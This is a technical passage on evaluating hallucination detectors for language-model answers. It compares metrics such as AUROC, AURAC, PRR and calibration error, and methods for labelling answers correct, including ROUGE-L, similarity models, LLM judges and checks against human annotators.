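Suppose detector A scores 40% of the incorrect answers higher than any correct answer, and the scores of the other incorrect answers are mixed randomly with those of the correct ones. Detector B scores 40% of the correct answers lower than any incorrect answer, and the scores of the other correct answers are mixed randomly with those of the incorrect ones. Both have an AUROC of 0.70. If a developer tolerates false alarms on 1% of correct answers, A catches 41% of the mistakes and B catches less than 2%. If the developer wants to catch 95% of the mistakes, A flags 92% of the correct answers and B flags 57%. A would be better for blocking answers automatically, and B for choosing which answers can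 skip review.

The first of these comparisons uses recall at a fixed false-alarm rate, which is the height of the ROC curve at that rate. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports recall at a 1% false-alarm rate, because wrongly flagging authentic media is harmful and a detector with a strong AUROC can still be unusable at a strict cut-off. The second comparison fixes recall instead, using the false-alarm rate at 95% recall, which *D²HScore* (2025), a paper on a hallucination detector, defines as FPR@95.

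A default cut-off is a poor substitute for a chosen one. A detector called LASTED had an AUROC of 0.81 on the hardest images in *REALIS* (2026), a dataset for testing detectors of AI-generated images. At the software's default cut-off of 0.5, it caught only 12% of the generated images, because it scored nearly all images, real and generated, below 0.5. A lower cut-off would have caught more of them.

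Many papers report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall at one cut-off. F1 ignores correct answers left unflagged, so a detector can score well by flagging nearly everything. In *REALIS*, the detector with the second-highest F1 flagged 59% of the real images. On MedGemma-4B's endoscopy answers, flagging every answer would give an F1 of 0.87.

The endoscopy benchmark acknowledges that clinical use needs a fixed operating point, and favours high recall because a clinician would review the flagged answers. It argues that its best detector, ReXTrust, would probably have acceptable precision at 80% recall, since its AUROC is above 79% on all five models. This inference is weak because precision also depends on the share of answers that are hallucinated. If the scores of correct and incorrect answers followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.80 would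 have to flag 36% of the correct answers to reach 80% recall. Its precision would then be 86% if 74% of answers were hallucinated, as for one model in the benchmark, but only 10% if 5% were.

Recall at a strict false-alarm rate is also noisy. With 200 correct answers, a 1% rate allows two false alarms, so the cut-off depends on the few correct answers with the highest scores. The developer should set the cut-off on separate data and report both the recall and the false-alarm rate on the test set. *HalluScan* chooses the cut-off for its F1 scores on a validation split.

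### The same cut-off for two medical models

Using the same numerical cut-off for two models doesn't make them comparable. Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) show this in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*. They gave 1,273 questions in the style of US medical exams to 13 models built to choose among fixed options. Each model returns a probability for the option it picks, and one minus that probability can serve as a detector score.

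Two of the models, Mercury Decide and Clef, had similar accuracy (85.2% and 84.8%) and the same AUROC, 0.865. But among the answers to which they gave a probability of at least 0.90, Mercury Decide was wrong 7.4% of the time (77 of 1,042) and Clef 3.4% (28 of 832). A hospital that accepted such answers without review would have more than twice the error rate with Mercury Decide as with Clef.

The same cut-off flagged 59% of Mercury Decide's errors and 11% of its correct answers, compared with 86% and 25% for Clef. Coverage, the share of answers kept, was 82% for Mercury Decide and 65% for Clef. Clef let fewer errors through partly because it sent many more correct answers to review, so this result does not show that its probabilities are better at separating right from wrong. A fair comparison would pick a separate cut-off for each model so that both keep the same share of answers.

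An error rate reported without its coverage can make very different models look alike. Kev 4B, the least accurate of the 13 models, and Decider V1.1 27B were both wrong on 3.0% of their answers that scored 0.90 or above. 199 of Kev 4B's answers (16%) scored that high, compared with 963 of Decider's (76%).

### Withholding the riskiest answers

If a system withholds its riskiest answers, its developer needs to know how accurate the rest are. Rejection accuracy at X% is the model's accuracy on the X% of questions with the lowest detector scores. Farquhar and colleagues average it over all values of X and call the result the area under the rejection-accuracy curve (AURAC).

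In the ten-answer example, the model's accuracy is 60%. Keeping only the five answers with the lowest scores raises it to 80%, and keeping only the lowest three raises it to 100%. The AURAC is the average accuracy across every number of answers kept, from one to ten, which is 0.80 here.

The risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among the kept answers, rather than their accuracy, against coverage, so the area under it is one minus the AURAC. Freyer and colleagues plot this curve for all 13 models, keeping or dropping answers with identical probabilities together. Coverage here counts only answers in the evaluation, so questions that the model itself refused may already be missing.

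The rejection accuracy curve is more useful than the area under it (AURAC) when two detectors' curves cross. Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy and P(True), which asks the model whether its own claim is true, on 150 claims from biographies written by GPT-4. Semantic entropy had the higher AURAC and gave higher accuracy when the system withheld less than 20% of the claims, but P(True) was slightly more accurate when the system withheld more.

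The AURAC also rises with the accuracy of the model that writes the answers. A useless detector withholds answers at random, which leaves the accuracy of the rest unchanged on average, so its AURAC equals the model's accuracy a. A perfect detector's AURAC is

a(1 − ln a)

on a large test set. If a model is right 30% of the time, a perfect detector has an AURAC of 0.66. If it is right 90% of the time, a useless one has 0.90.

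Results in *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) show how large the effect can be. On answers by Llama-2-7B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.784 on TriviaQA and 0.785 on SQuAD, a set of general-knowledge questions. Its AURAC was 0.745 on TriviaQA but 0.405 on SQuAD. The detector ranked the answers equally well on both, so the gap in AURAC is mostly due to how often the model was right.

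This dependence is sometimes desirable. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (Till, Smeaton and colleagues, 2025) pooled the answers of several models, chose the most common one, and used the disagreement among them as the detector score. Compared with the best single model in each team, accuracy rose by an average of 1.33%, AUROC by 1.84% and AURAC by 2.75%. The AURAC combines the improvements in answers and detection, which suits a user who gets both, but it would be wrong to credit the whole 2.75% to the detector.

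### The prediction rejection ratio

The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) is meant to remove the effect of the model's accuracy. It measures how far a detector gets from random withholding towards perfect withholding:

PRR = (area for the detector − area for random order) / (area for perfect order − area for random order)

A PRR of 1 is perfect, 0 is chance, and a negative value is worse than chance. For the ten answers, the three areas are 0.80, 0.60 and 0.89, so the PRR is 0.71.

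Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025) report all three measures in *The Map of Misbelief*. EigenScore, a detector that measures how much a model's internal representations vary across sampled answers, had a higher AUROC on Mistral's answers (0.79) than on Gemma's (0.72). Its PRR was also higher on Mistral's answers (0.59 compared with 0.44), but its AURAC was lower (0.74 compared with 0.77). A reader who saw only the AURAC would think the detector works better on Gemma's answers, even though it ranks them worse.

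Two versions of the PRR share the same name. Agnimo and colleagues compute the average quality of the answers that remain, as in the calculation above. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, replace each withheld answer with a correct one and compute the error rate over the whole set. With yes-or-no labels, this second version equals 2 × AUROC − 1, so it adds no information to the AUROC. For the ten answers, the AUROC is 0.8125 and both sides of this equation are 0.625.

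The table shows these measures for the detector from the start of this section, which flags 80% of the incorrect answers and 10% of the correct ones, and gives each answer only one of two scores. Values in brackets are for a detector with no skill.

| Measure | Half of answers incorrect | 5% incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.85 (0.50) | 0.85 (0.50) |
| Precision of the flags | 0.89 (0.50) | 0.30 (0.05) |
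| AUPRC | 0.81 (0.50) | 0.25 (0.05) |
| AURAC | 0.73 (0.50) | 0.99 (0.95) |
| PRR, kept answers only | 0.67 (0) | 0.73 (0) |
| PRR, withheld answers replaced | 0.70 (0) | 0.70 (0) |

As mistakes become rarer, the AUPRC falls and the AURAC rises, even if the detector stays the same. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) describes the PRR as independent of classification performance. For yes-or-no labels, this is exactly true of the version with replacement but only roughly true of the other version.

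The PRR is most useful when quality is a matter of degree. Agnimo and colleagues graded each long answer by combining the number and the share of its claims that Wikipedia passages supported. To compute an AUROC, they had to count every answer graded below 0.5 as an error. They computed the PRR from the grades directly, so an answer graded 0.1 counted as worse than one graded 0.45.

*Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Uncertainty Quantification of AI Agents* (2026) computes the PRR over only the first half of the withholding curve, on the grounds that rejecting more than half of an agent's attempts is impractical. This restriction is sensible and would also improve the AURAC, which gives keeping 10% of the answers as much weight as keeping 90%. Papers should state the range they use, since values computed over different ranges aren't comparable.

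### Calibration

Del and colleagues call a signal discriminative if correct answers tend to get higher confidence than incorrect ones, and calibrated if answers given confidence p are correct about a fraction p of the time. The AUROC measures only discrimination, so a detector with a high AUROC can still give misleading probabilities.

A detector can have good calibration or a high AUROC without having the other. If 5% of a model's answers are wrong, a detector that gives every answer a 0.05 probability of being wrong is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5. A detector that outputs 0.51 for every incorrect answer and 0.49 for every correct one has an AUROC of 1 but is poorly calibrated, because those probabilities should be 1 and 0.

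The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). *HalluScan* sorts answers into ten bins by predicted probability of hallucination and computes

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |observed rate in bin b − mean prediction in bin b|

where n_b is the number of answers in the bin and N the total.

Two more models from the medical study show what the ECE measures. Jev gave 877 answers a probability of at least 0.90, with a mean of 0.982, and 98.3% of them were correct. Solar Decide gave 1,017 answers such a probability, with nearly the same mean, 0.979, but only 89.2% were correct. A doctor could therefore trust a stated probability of 98% from Jev but not from Solar Decide. The bin for probabilities of at least 0.90 alone adds 0.07 to Solar Decide's ECE and less than 0.001 to Jev's.

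Freyer and colleagues also report the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for an incorrect one). Lower is better. The score reflects calibration and discrimination, but it also depends on the base rate. Always predicting the model's overall accuracy would score about 0.10 on the answers of the most accurate of the 13 models and 0.22 on those of the least accurate. The actual scores were 0.071 and 0.173.

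Both measures need scores meant as probabilities. Semantic entropy can exceed 1, so its ECE is meaningless unless it is first converted to a probability. Del and colleagues chose the AUROC because models often state their confidence on a distorted scale. Agnimo and colleagues use the rank-calibration error, which measures how consistently higher uncertainty goes with lower expected quality and doesn't require probabilities.

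Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. With enough labelled answers, a developer can replace each score with the error rate observed among answers with similar scores, and the AUROC stays the same as long as this keeps the scores in order. But the fix depends on the base rate of incorrect answers. If a detector is calibrated on data where half of the answers are incorrect and then used where 5% are, answers scored 0.5 will be wrong only 5% of the time, assuming the score distributions for correct and incorrect answers stay the same.

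### Which measure for which use

| Use of the detector | Measure beside the AUROC | What to state with it |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviews the flagged answers | Precision and recall at the planned cut-off, or the AUPRC if the cut-off is still open | Share of incorrect answers, in the test and expected in use |
| The system blocks answers, and false alarms are costly | Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate | Number of correct answers in the test |
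| The system clears answers, and missed mistakes are costly | False-alarm rate at a fixed recall | Number of incorrect answers in the test |
| The system withholds its riskiest answers | Risk-coverage curve, with the AURAC as a summary | The model's accuracy with nothing withheld |
| Answers have graded quality | PRR | Which version, and over what range |
| Users see a probability, or software weighs it against costs | ECE and Brier score | Base rate of the data used for calibration |

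Researchers can't anticipate every use, but they can publish the detector score and correctness label for each answer. Freyer and colleagues released the chosen option, its correctness and the available probabilities for every question, so a hospital that wants a different cut-off can calculate the resulting error rate and coverage.

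## Labelling answers as correct or incorrect

All of these measures take the correctness labels as given. If the labels change, the AUROC changes, even though the model's answers and the detector scores stay the same. Researchers have labelled answers by matching text exactly, counting shared words, measuring similarity with a neural network, and asking an LLM judge.

### Exact match and ROUGE-L

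Exact match counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to a reference answer, usually ignoring capitals and punctuation. If the reference is "Portugal", then "Portugal." is marked correct but "It's Portugal" is not. This works for multiple-choice letters but is too strict for models that reply in sentences.

Overlap metrics give partial credit for shared words. The usual one in this field is ROUGE-L, which comes from research on summaries. It finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps. If that series has L words, then

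precision = L / (words in the answer)

recall = L / (words in the reference)

F1 = 2L / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

Most papers use the F1 version and call an answer correct if its score reaches a cut-off.

*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak et al., 2025) gives examples of how labelling by word overlap goes wrong. In one, the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, the reference answer is "1813", and the model answers "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The two answers share one word, so precision is 1/12, recall is 1, and F1 is 2/13, or 0.15. With a cut-off of 0.3, this correct answer is labelled "incorrect".

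Another question is how many episodes season 14 of *Grey's Anatomy* had. The reference is "24 episodes" and the model answered "23 episodes". The two share only the word "episodes", so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. The wrong answer is labelled correct at a threshold of 0.3, and also at 0.5 if the rule is "at least 0.5".

The first kind of error is more common, according to Janiak and colleagues. When the reference is a single word, an answer containing it passes a cut-off of 0.3 only if it has five words or fewer, and a cut-off of 0.5 only if it has three or fewer. "It was published in 1813" scores 0.33, so it counts as correct in a paper that uses the lower cut-off and incorrect in one that uses the higher.

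Using recall alone removes the penalty for length. If the required recall is 1, the long Austen answer passes and "23 episodes" fails, as they should. But "1811, 1812 or 1813" also passes, so a model could score well by listing guesses. No version of ROUGE-L recognises synonyms, so for a question about what a topographic map shows, "elevation" scores zero against the reference "relief".

### Similarity models and trained checkers

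Embedding methods are meant to compare meanings instead of words. A neural network turns each text into one or more vectors, and similarity is the cosine of the angle between vectors from the two texts. SentenceBERT uses one vector for each text. BERTScore uses one for each token, pairs every token with its closest match in the other text, and combines these similarities into precision, recall and F1.

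These methods recognise some synonyms, but they measure how similar two texts are, and similar texts can give different answers, as "23 episodes" and "24 episodes" do. Janiak and colleagues tested how well several metrics separated the answers that GPT-4o-mini labelled correct from those it labelled incorrect. BERTScore was meant to improve on word-counting metrics such as ROUGE-L but did worse, with an AUROC of 0.769 against 0.878 on Llama's answers and 0.730 against 0.825 on Mistral's.

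AlignScore is a smaller language model trained to check whether one text is consistent with another. Its training data include examples of paraphrase, fact checking and textual entailment (whether one sentence follows from another). *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared seven labelling methods on answers to factual questions, and AlignScore was one of the better ones. Its scores clearly separated correct from incorrect answers and didn't depend on answer length. It seems a reasonable choice for someone who can't afford to run a large judge.

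### Choosing a cut-off

All of these scores are continuous, but the AUROC needs yes-or-no labels, so evaluators have to pick a cut-off. The table shows the cut-offs that Santilli and colleagues list from published evaluations, alongside the ones they tested themselves.

| Labelling method | Cut-offs in earlier papers | Cut-offs that Santilli and colleagues tested |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, F1 | 0.5, or a range from 0.1 to 1.0 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 |
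| ROUGE-L, recall | None listed | 1.0 |
| ROUGE-1 (shared single words), F1 | A range from 0.1 to 1.0 | 0.1 |
| SQuAD F1 (shared words in any order) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| BERTScore | None listed | 0.8 |
| SentenceBERT | 0.9 | 0.4, 0.9 |
| AlignScore | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LLM judge | Not needed | Not needed |

Kuhn and colleagues' original paper on semantic entropy is among those that use a cut-off of 0.5 for ROUGE-L. Janiak and colleagues use 0.3 for ROUGE-L and cite Farquhar and colleagues for it, but Farquhar and colleagues applied that cut-off to SQuAD F1, as listed above. The difference probably matters little, because the two metrics are nearly the same for one-word references. It does suggest that researchers take cut-offs from earlier papers more often than they test them.

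Santilli and colleagues found that the best cut-off for ROUGE-L F1 and SentenceBERT varied between datasets and depended heavily on how wordy the answers were. A badly chosen cut-off can give nearly every answer the same label. AlignScore and ROUGE-L recall were much less sensitive.

The cut-off can also change which detector scores best. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, tested several detectors on GPT-3.5-turbo's answers to TriviaQA questions and varied only the ROUGE-L cut-off. Negative log-likelihood, which sums the negative log-probabilities of an answer's tokens, did worse than the other detectors at cut-offs below 0.2 and better than all of them above 0.8. This is probably because only very short answers can score above 0.8 when the reference is a word or two, and this detector gives short answers low uncertainty scores.

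Huang and colleagues propose dropping the cut-off and using the rank-calibration error, which accepts graded quality scores. This removes the need to choose one but does not fix the quality metric, under which the Austen answer would still count as poor, with a score of 0.15.

Freedom to choose how answers are labelled makes it easy to overstate a detector's performance, deliberately or not. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) counts how often each of 14 detectors and simple baselines placed in the top three on question-answering data, first with results averaged over several LLM judges and then with whichever labelling method suited that detector best. The rate rose for 13 of the 14. For perplexity it went from 12.5% to 44.4%, and for the lowest probability of any single token it went from 12.5% to 50%.

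### What goes into a judge prompt

An LLM judge's labels depend on its prompt rather than on a cut-off, and the judge can detect the right year in a long sentence. The table gives one possible wording for each part of a prompt.

| Part | Example wording | Error it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "Decide whether the answer agrees with a reference. Do not use your own knowledge." | Marking answers by the judge's own beliefs |
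| Question | The question exactly as the model received it | Missing equivalences that hold only in context |
| Reference answers | "Any one of these is sufficient", or "All of these are required" | Treating a list of alternatives as a checklist, or the reverse |
| Candidate answer | The one answer being labelled, between clear markers | Following instructions that appear inside the answer |
| Permitted verdicts | "Reply with one word: correct, incorrect or refusal." | Replies that software can't turn into a label |
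| Rule for partial answers | "If a required item is missing, the answer is incorrect." | Giving half-right answers different labels at random |
| Rule for hedged answers | "Ignore expressions of doubt. Label the answer that the response settles on." | Marking doubt as if it were error |
| Rule for multiple answers | "If the response offers several alternatives and doesn't choose, it is incorrect." | Rewarding lists of guesses |

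Labelling an answer requires seeing the question, because many answers are equivalent to the reference only in context. "Elevation" and "relief" mean much the same on a map, but not in a sentence about pain. Santilli and colleagues told their human annotators that an answer must convey the same meaning as the reference in the context of the question, a rule that works equally well for an LLM judge. They also told annotators not to rely on their own knowledge or look anything up. Extra detail was acceptable unless it contradicted the reference, but an answer that left out essential information was "not equivalent".

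The references need an explanation because datasets list answers either as alternatives or as items that are all required, and a judge given only the list has to guess which. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) includes a biomedical question that asks which genes affect patients' response to the drug warfarin, for which the dataset lists 12 genes. The model answered "VKORC1 and CYP2C9", two of the 12, and got full marks. If the 12 are alternatives, the answer is correct, and its ROUGE-L score against either gene alone is exactly 0.5. If all 12 are required, the model missed ten.

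If a dataset includes known wrong answers, giving them to the judge along with the correct ones also helps, as Li and colleagues do. This is especially useful for popular misconceptions, which the judge might otherwise mark as correct.

No prompt can correct a bad reference answer, though. The same paper by Wang and colleagues includes the question "last time east won nba all star game" with the reference answer "2014", which becomes wrong the next time the East wins.

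The verdicts must come from a fixed list. Farquhar and colleagues allowed "yes" and "no". Janiak and colleagues allowed "correct", "incorrect" and "refuse", and counted refusals as hallucinations. The third verdict still records refusals separately, so researchers can decide later how to count them.

A grading prompt can easily omit rules for partial, hedged and multiple answers. The prompt of Janiak and colleagues has no such rules and gives four examples instead: a wrong name, a correct answer in a long sentence, and two refusals. None of the examples is partial, hedged or a list of alternatives. The prompt also opens with an instruction to answer the question briefly, apparently left over from the prompt for the model being tested. GPT-4o-mini presumably inferred the grading task from the examples, but a stricter prompt would have been easy to write.

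Some cases are still a matter of judgement. One could reasonably give credit for two genes out of 12, or decide that "Spain or Portugal" is half right and exclude it. Such choices are acceptable if the rule is set before anyone sees the results and the paper includes the judge's prompt.

Even with a good prompt, different judges give somewhat different labels. Ielanskyi and colleagues estimate that with a single judge, this variation can give a detector's AUROC a standard deviation of up to 0.04, which is as large as many published gaps between detectors. They recommend computing the AUROC separately for several combinations of judge and prompt, then averaging the results. Using four judges roughly halves the standard deviation, and using more than about ten adds little.

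### The same answers with two sets of labels

The main experiment of Janiak and colleagues shows most clearly how much the choice between ROUGE-L and a judge matters. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 answer 3,610 questions from NQ-Open (real Google searches), 3,842 from TriviaQA and 4,150 from SQuAD. They labelled one low-temperature answer per question and drew ten more samples for the detectors that need them, as Farquhar and colleagues did.

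They tested six detectors, including the already mentioned perplexity, semantic entropy and EigenScore. Of the other three, length-normalized entropy measures uncertainty over the sampled answers, adjusted for their length, while LogDet and eRank measure how spread out the model's internal activations are. The researchers then computed every AUROC twice, once with labels from ROUGE-L at a cut-off of 0.3 and once with labels from GPT-4o-mini.

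The largest drop among these detectors was for perplexity on Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this, including in its abstract, as a fall of 45.9%, which is the drop of 0.268 divided by the lower value, 0.584. A percentage fall is normally calculated from the starting value, which gives 31%. The paper does use the starting value in its comparison of prompts, so the same drop for eRank appears as 20.2% in one place and 16.7% in another. Neither percentage accounts for the fact that an AUROC of 0.5 is chance. Perplexity went from 0.352 above chance to 0.084 above it, losing about three quarters of its apparent skill.

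The table shows averages over the three datasets, with the ROUGE-L value first and the judge value second. In the few-shot columns, the prompt included five example questions with short answers.

| Detector | Llama, no examples | Mistral, no examples | Llama, few-shot | Mistral, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 → 0.725 | 0.737 → 0.570 | 0.783 → 0.784 | 0.777 → 0.635 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.547 → 0.617 | 0.679 → 0.633 | 0.738 → 0.759 | 0.754 → 0.659 |
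| Semantic entropy | 0.751 → 0.760 | 0.782 → 0.712 | 0.742 → 0.773 | 0.750 → 0.732 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 → 0.686 | 0.817 → 0.656 | 0.761 → 0.746 | 0.760 → 0.694 |
| eRank | 0.765 → 0.638 | 0.765 → 0.611 | 0.707 → 0.678 | 0.830 → 0.697 |
| LogDet | 0.545 → 0.520 | 0.678 → 0.544 | 0.659 → 0.648 | 0.679 → 0.641 |

Without examples in the prompt, replacing ROUGE-L labels with the LLM judge's raised the AUROC in 8 of the 36 combinations of detector, model and dataset. On Llama's answers, the AUROC of length-normalized entropy rose on all three datasets, and that of semantic entropy rose from 0.769 to 0.832 on TriviaQA.

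Semantic entropy was among the more stable detectors, although its score fell by 0.107 on Mistral's answers to NQ-Open. Its ranking changed more, from first in none of the four columns with ROUGE-L labels to first in three with judge labels. A reader choosing a detector from the ROUGE-L results for Mistral would have picked EigenScore or eRank. The researchers, who had adapted eRank themselves, acknowledge that it looked promising until they changed the labels.

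Mistral's results moved so much because ROUGE-L marked most of its correct answers as incorrect. Without examples, Mistral's accuracy on NQ-Open was 7.8% according to ROUGE-L and 39.0% according to the judge, so ROUGE-L marked as incorrect at least four fifths of the answers that the judge called correct. The few that passed were mostly short, which helps any detector that responds to length.

Few-shot prompts narrow the gap between ROUGE-L and the LLM judge because the model copies the short format of the examples, which makes its answers more like the references. With these prompts, Llama's accuracy on NQ-Open was 28.1% by ROUGE-L and 29.2% by the judge. Averaged over the six detectors, the AUROCs from the two sets of labels differed by 0.053 without examples and 0.018 with them. For Mistral the difference shrank only from 0.122 to 0.082, and for length-normalized entropy it grew.

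The paper reports even larger changes in the AUPRC, but these partly reflect a change in the base rate. On TriviaQA, ROUGE-L labelled 71% of Mistral's answers incorrect and the judge labelled 35% incorrect, so the chance level of the AUPRC fell by half. Semantic entropy's AUPRC fell from 0.808 to 0.510, which the paper counts as a drop of 58.3%, but its margin over chance rose from 0.10 to 0.16.

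Human annotators agreed with the judge far more often than with ROUGE-L, so the judge's AUROC of 0.584 for perplexity is the more credible of the two. It still isn't the true AUROC, because the judge also mislabels some answers.

### Overlap and similarity labels since then

Ielanskyi and colleagues list 14 evaluations from 2020 to 2025. Seven relied only on overlap or similarity scores, five used an LLM judge, and two used people. LLM judges have since become more common, but the older methods are still used.

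Wang and colleagues published their detector in October 2025, two months after the relabelling experiment. It measures the effective rank of the model's activations, the same kind of quantity as eRank but computed across several sampled answers. They count an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score is at least 0.5. They argue that with short reference answers, ROUGE-L works like a teacher who looks for keywords, while embedding similarity can change because of a harmless extra word. They recommend more robust methods for long answers.

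This defence is partly right. The answers they print are mostly a few words long, and Llama's few-shot results above show that ROUGE-L can come close to a judge on short answers. But the problem with "23 episodes" remains even when answers are short, and their detector's average lead over the next best is only 0.002 to 0.003. Relabelling moved most averages in the table above by far more than that, so these results don't show which detector is better.

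*Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts an answer as correct only if it scores above 0.5 on BLEURT, a neural network that measures how close a text is to a reference. The paper also reports an evaluation with GPT-4o, which is a sensible way to keep results comparable with older papers.

The best argument for keeping the old labels is that they allow a new detector to be compared with published results. Reporting results under both sets of labels takes little extra compute, because labelling a few thousand short answers with a small judge takes much less than sampling ten answers to every question.

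### When a program can check the answer

For some tasks, a program can check an answer without comparing it with a reference text. It can run generated code against unit tests, or compare the final number in a solution with the known result. Ielanskyi and colleagues call this exact correctness. The check requires no cut-off or judge, so anyone who repeats it gets the same labels.

They used an exact check for code from BigCodeBench, a set of practical Python problems, and for COLLIE, which asks for text that meets formal constraints such as a set number of words. Two texts can satisfy the same COLLIE constraints and have nothing else in common, so a judge that compares an answer's meaning with a reference marks good answers wrong. Only the largest judges, with a prompt rewritten for such tasks, produced detector rankings at all similar to those from the exact check.

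Li and colleagues instead used their LLM judge for every task, even code and mathematics. Using one procedure is convenient, but a judge that reads a program can only estimate whether it works. Running the program would show whether it works in most cases.

Exact checking solves the labelling problem only to the extent that the check captures what "correct" means. Unit tests can miss a bug. A program that compares numbers must treat 0.5 and 1/2 as equal, and it will accept a correct number reached by faulty reasoning. Exact checking also doesn't work for most factual questions, because their answers are free text. Results on code tasks can't be used to choose a detector for trivia, because Ielanskyi and colleagues found that different detectors did well on different kinds of task.

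## Checking the LLM judge against human annotators

An AUROC computed from an LLM judge's labels means little unless the judge agrees with people about which answers are correct. Agreement on one kind of answer is also weak evidence of agreement on another. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 agreed well with human annotators about ordinary medical concepts but much less about altered ones. Each new dataset or answering model therefore needs its own comparison of the judge with human annotators, usually on a few hundred answers.

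### Drawing and labelling the sample

The sample should be random within each combination of dataset and answering model, so that no combination dominates. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) drew 25 answers from each of 12 combinations of two datasets, two model families and three training stages.

The number of incorrect answers in the sample matters as much as its total size. If a judge mislabels about 10% of incorrect answers, measuring that rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 140 incorrect answers. If the model gets one question in ten wrong, annotators would have to label about 1,400 randomly chosen answers to find that many, and few studies come close to labeling so many.

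Annotators should see the question, the reference answers and the model's answer, but not the judge's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to decide whether items recommended by a model exist in a catalogue. Its labelling form showed annotators the judge's verdict, which the paper acknowledges pulls their labels towards that verdict. *Tiny Moves* (2026) used a better procedure, in which two people worked without seeing each other's labels or the judge's. Both followed the exact prompt given to the judge, so differences in instructions can't explain any disagreement.

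One annotator per answer isn't enough when the task is hard. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan et al., 2026) introduces TRIVIA+, a set of 3,224 answers that models wrote from reference passages of up to 94,000 characters. A pool of 18 annotators marked each sentence as supported by the passage, contradicted by it, not mentioned in it, or supplementary. After two rounds of training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two who agreed were right 89% of the time. If there were only two possible labels and annotators made mistakes independently, two who agreed would be right 92% of the time, so the annotators probably tended to make the same mistakes. Even with independent mistakes, a majority of three such annotators would be right only about 87% of the time.

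For the first third of the data, Chen and colleagues started with two annotators per sample. They added two more if the first two disagreed, and another two if fewer than three of the four agreed, so harder samples got more annotators. They then dropped the weakest annotators using the Dawid–Skene model, which estimates each annotator's error rates from how often the annotators agree with one another. The other two thirds got three annotators per sample, so the paper's figure of "up to 6" annotations applies only to the first third.

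Researchers should measure how well the annotators agree with each other before bringing in the judge, to learn how much agreement they can reasonably expect from it. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tests judges against this baseline. Pairs of annotators had an average Cohen's kappa of 0.801 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and a judge passes if its average kappa with the annotators is within one standard deviation of that. The judges that passed scored between 0.781 and 0.816.

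Researchers also need to decide in advance how to settle disagreements between annotators, because the rule can greatly affect the results. One judge in the healthcare review agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items, but with the majority of experts on only 51%. *Tiny Moves* counted an error only when both annotators had flagged it, which gives a lower error rate than either annotator's own labels would. An odd number of annotators and a majority vote avoid both problems.

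### Reading the confusion table

Suppose annotators have labelled 200 answers, and the judge's labels compare with theirs as follows.

| | People: incorrect | People: correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: incorrect | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| Judge: correct | 8 | 178 | 186 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The judge's labels match the human labels on 190 of 200 answers (95%), but a judge that labelled every answer as correct would match on 90%. The judge labelled 8 of the 20 incorrect answers as correct, an error rate of 40% on the class that a hallucination detector is supposed to find. Its error rate on the 180 correct answers is 1.1%.

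Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement, here 0.95. P_e is the agreement expected if the judge assigned its labels at random in the same proportions. The judge labels 7% of answers incorrect and human annotators label 10% incorrect, so P_e is 0.07 × 0.10 + 0.93 × 0.90, or 0.844. Kappa is (0.95 − 0.844) / (1 − 0.844), or 0.68.

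Kappa is more informative than percent agreement, but it still combines two error rates in one number, and it varies with the share of incorrect answers. If the same judge, with the same error rates, labelled a dataset in which half of the answers were incorrect, agreement would fall to 79% and kappa to 0.59. It is better to report the two error rates separately, along with their uncertainty. The 40% error rate above is estimated from only 20 answers and has a 95% interval of 22% to 61%.

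Reading the table by rows, 8 of the 186 answers that the judge labelled correct (4.3%) are actually incorrect, and 2 of the 14 that it labelled incorrect (14%) are actually correct. These contamination rates help determine how far the judge's errors can shift a detector's AUROC.

*Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal question answering, includes the full table of results for its judge, so readers can do these calculations themselves. The judge agreed with people on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers, which works out to a kappa of 0.74. Two of the researchers labelled the answers independently, and the kappa between them was 0.88. The judge rejected 15% of the answers that people called correct, often because they were not specific enough, and accepted only 3% of those that people called incorrect.

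Similar average scores don't show that an LLM judge and human raters agree on individual answers, so their labels need to be compared answer by answer. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), GPT-5.4 and human raters graded a student policy assistant's answers from 0 to 2. On whether the answers stuck to the retrieved documents, their averages were 1.667 and 1.632, which the paper calls closely aligned. But weighted kappa, which counts near misses as smaller disagreements, was only 0.400. The judge and the raters gave similar numbers of high and low grades, but often to different answers. On correctness, the judge scored 0.2 points higher on average, and kappa was 0.144.

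### Published checks of correctness judges

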